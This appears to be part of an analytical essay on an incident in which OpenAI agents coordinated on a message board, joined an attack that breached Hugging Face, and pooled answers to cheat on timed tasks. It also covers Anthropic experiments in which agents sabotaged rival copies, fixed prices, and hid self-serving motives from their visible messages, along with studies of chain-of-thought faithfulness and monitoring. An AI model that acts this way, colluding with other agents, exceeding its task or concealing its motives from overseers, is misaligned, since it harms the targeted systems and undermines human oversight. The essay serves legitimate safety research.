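Other cases suggest other motives. One agent promised to take part, tried to delay, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. It cited fairness, the value to others, and its own poor prospects. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

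Investigators could test whether "sacrifice" is the right word by comparing how often agents volunteered when they thought they could still pass and when they thought they could not. If almost all the volunteers already thought they could not pass, "using up a spent run" would be a more accurate description.

The agents' English also needs some interpretation. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way that they expected to disqualify it. "Sacrifice" may have become a label for a type of experiment, with little of its usual moral meaning. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project, and didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI.

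### Had OpenAI trained the agents to collaborate?

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. The agents on the message board were working on separate tasks and communicating without that tool. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

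Agents had also improvised communication channels in rare cases during earlier training. OpenAI's technical report states that training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

The board and its inboxes were therefore emergent in the sense that nobody programmed or specifically rewarded them. It would be misleading to call the agents' general readiness to ask each other for help emergent, because OpenAI had trained them to work together in other settings. How much that training contributed is less certain, because OpenAI's account comes from reviewing past training runs. A firmer test would compare similar models trained with and without multi-agent tasks.

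Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, and that confirming this would help show how readily such coordination arises under different kinds of training.

The technical report also describes how a cue could turn into a signal. Agents often left notes in shared storage, either as a kind of memory for themselves or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and sometimes started using the same place to communicate. But not every exchange began this way. In OpenAI's timeline, the first entry on the earlier message board, dated 12 May, was already a request to other agents for a missing file.

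### How the investigators inferred motives

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. To find out why agents joined the attack, they had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and tag every motive expressed. The AI readers tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective.

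The low figure for helping peers is surprising given how often agents wrote about the collective, but it applies only to the decision to join the attack. Agents also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. The tags overlap, with an average of nearly four per agent, so they do not show which motive was decisive. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail.

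Some of the evidence about motives doesn't depend on what agents wrote. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits well with the idea that agents turned to each other when they were stuck.

The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It produced well over a thousand pages, much of which they had to take on trust. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

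OpenAI also allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others. The word "sacrifice" appears in the agents' original messages and reasoning, but the passages that call helping others "altruistic" are paraphrases, so that word may have been the investigators' choice.

### How far written reasoning explains a choice

A language model's chain of thought becomes part of its input, so the written reasoning can affect what the agent does. Internal activity that never appears in the text can also affect it. The written reasoning is therefore at best a partial record of why the agent acted, and it may sometimes be a plausible explanation for an action that had another cause.

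Something can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These rates may not hold for current agents, because the models tested are now old and an agent working for days probably has to write down more of its planning than a model answering one question.

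The message-board transcripts give some reasons to take agents' written reasoning seriously. Agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, which would be strange if they were writing to look good. OpenAI also reports that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Written reasoning can therefore help predict what agents will do, even if it leaves out some of the causes.

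But what an agent writes may have little influence on what it does next. Agents often expressed ethical doubts and carried on. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. The first agent might have continued without that message, so what looks like persuasion may have had no effect.

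To find out, researchers could restart the agent many times from the moment before it read the message, sometimes with "GO", sometimes with "STOP" and sometimes with no message. They could also delete the ethical doubt from its reasoning and see whether its choice changed. These text changes would be the counterpart of an activation intervention. Both tests would require the internal model, which OpenAI stopped running on 25 July.

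Agents' references to their peers raise the same problem. One agent wrote that it should continue because "peers" were doing the same. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have cited their peers to justify something they were already inclined to do, so it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced each other.

### An archive of posts without the reasoning

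A separate public archive, collusion.wiki, contains about 18,000 posts that agents wrote on public websites, mostly on an old German-language wiki. Its unnamed compilers believe the agents belonged to OpenAI, because many said so in their usernames and because of the network addresses behind the posts. They also think this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents were answering timed series of questions, and many had the same questions as agents that had already finished. They began by posting useful links in late May. From 16 June, they asked each other for answers and pooled their results, making about 13,000 edits in a week.

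In the archive, "collude" means cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way that the developers did not intend. Unlike the ordinary sense of the word, this definition doesn't require the agents to have a secret agreement or to know that they were breaking a rule. Two agents could therefore collude by posting answers on the wiki and using them, even if both thought the wiki was an approved tool.

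Posts alone can show what agents asked, what others replied and how quickly, but they reveal less about whether anyone used a reply. According to the archive, requests from OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually reached a page within minutes of an edit. This suggests that agents read the posts, but it is not evidence that the posts changed any answers. There is stronger evidence of use in one case, where an agent posted a technique and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

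The posts can't show why an agent left an answer for others. It might have wanted to help, hoped for answers in return, or saved the answer for its own later use. The authors acknowledge that the agents' chains of thought would give much better evidence about motives. The number of agents is also uncertain, because the archive contains over 3,700 self-chosen names and one agent could use several.

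### Testing groups of language models

Experiments can hold some of these conditions fixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several such experiments with the company's Claude models, and some of the results show how easily agents can appear to coordinate when they don't.

In one early test, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, multiple agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices in similar situations, which an observer might mistake for copying. The shared model has the same effect here as the shared prey had on the two predators.

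Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in. Some of this agreement probably arose because nearly identical agents read the same news and independently reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic's pricing experiment has a similar ambiguity. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those messages are strong evidence of collusion. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. Matching prices alone don't show collusion, because perfect competition would also produce them. In the standard theory of this game, sellers with equal costs undercut each other until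 they all charge cost. To show collusion, the prices would also have to stay above cost. Researchers could also raise one listed price artificially and see whether the others followed.

In another experiment, three copies of a model had conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Copies of every model Anthropic tested began sabotaging their rivals. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or remained unresolved.

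In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which version to keep, and the losers accepted the result. In one case, the agent that proposed the contest had written in its reasoning that its own version would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to choose a measure for that reason. An observer who read only the messages could have missed this unflattering motive and thought the settlement was fair. A LessWrong post with the same title, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, asks whether the cooperation was emergent or whether Anthropic had deliberately trained for it.

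Anthropic also tested whether agents share information that others need. Four agents discussed two options and then had to choose one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty came from the group discussion.

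A wrong vote could mean that an agent never mentioned its fact or that the others ignored it. Researchers could tell which happened by inserting the fact into the discussion themselves. If the group then chose correctly, the problem would be that the agent hadn't shared the fact, and otherwise that the others didn't use it.

Whether agents appear to "share" can also depend on how researchers define sharing. When groups of agents built a game together, Anthropic calculated "code sharing" from how much of each agent's files other agents had written. Two older models often worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both code sharing and merging. A high sharing score on its own could therefore indicate either teamwork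 or conflicting changes.

### Separating coordination from coincidence

Riedl's 2025 study, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a simpler task. Each agent in a group of ten proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

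Suppose the target is 300 and all ten agents guess 35, which makes 350. If they all respond to "too high" by going down to 25, the total falls to 250, which is too low. They may then keep moving up and down together only because they all receive the same feedback. To reach 300, they could all settle on 30, or half of them could go down to 25 while the others stayed at 35. The second solution requires the agents to behave in different but complementary ways.

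Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. For example, if two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, we can't learn anything about whether their choices match until we know both. The two choices together therefore provide one bit of information that neither provides alone.

According to the summary in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups given plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Instructing each agent to think about the others made the groups more stable. Performance improved only when the agents worked towards a common outcome and also took different roles, so synergy alone is not enough to establish useful teamwork.

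The experiment used models such as GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the best, but the method doesn't depend on the model. The method also doesn't rely on what agents write about cooperation. But the researcher told some agents to think about the others, so their improvement shows that the instruction worked, not that agents would develop that habit from reward alone.

### Steering an agent in the ultimatum game

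Researchers can also test whether a model's representation of a social concept affects its choices. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* with Llama 3.3, a language model whose internal activity researchers can change. In one of their four tasks, the ultimatum game, they told the model that another player with 100 tokens had offered it n of them. If the model accepted, it would keep n and the other player would keep the rest. If it refused, both would get nothing.

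The researchers tried three ways to make the model more altruistic. First, they changed its instructions. Second, they used a sparse autoencoder to find an "altruism" feature and set it to a high value. Third, they trained a probe on examples of altruistic behaviour and pushed the model's activations in the probe's direction. Across all four tasks, which also covered risk-taking and creativity, the two internal methods did better than basic instructions. Their advantage shrank when the instructions included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

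The results are evidence that internal changes can alter an agent's choices in the intended direction. But the ultimatum game is a poor test of whether the changes affect altruism specifically. Accepting an offer of 10 gives the agent 10 tokens and the other player 90, while refusing leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish agent and an altruistic one should therefore both accept. An agent that had only become more agreeable would probably accept too.

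In the dictator game, the agent itself divides the 100 tokens and the other player has no choice. Running both games would help separate the explanations:

| What the change increases | Response to an offer of 10 tokens | Division of its own 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Accepts | Gives more |
| Self-interest | Accepts | Gives less |
| Agreeableness | Accepts | No clear prediction |

The other player in Fan and colleagues' game was only described in a sentence of the prompt, so the experiment does not show how two agents come to cooperate. But researchers could use the same method on agents that write about sacrifice. They could show a reconstruction of the message board to a model whose activations they can change, and ask it to risk its own task for the others. If weakening the altruism direction made the model refuse more often, while random changes of equal size did not, altruism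 would be a more plausible part of the explanation. If the model volunteered just as often and still called this a sacrifice, its use of the word would probably have little to do with its choice.
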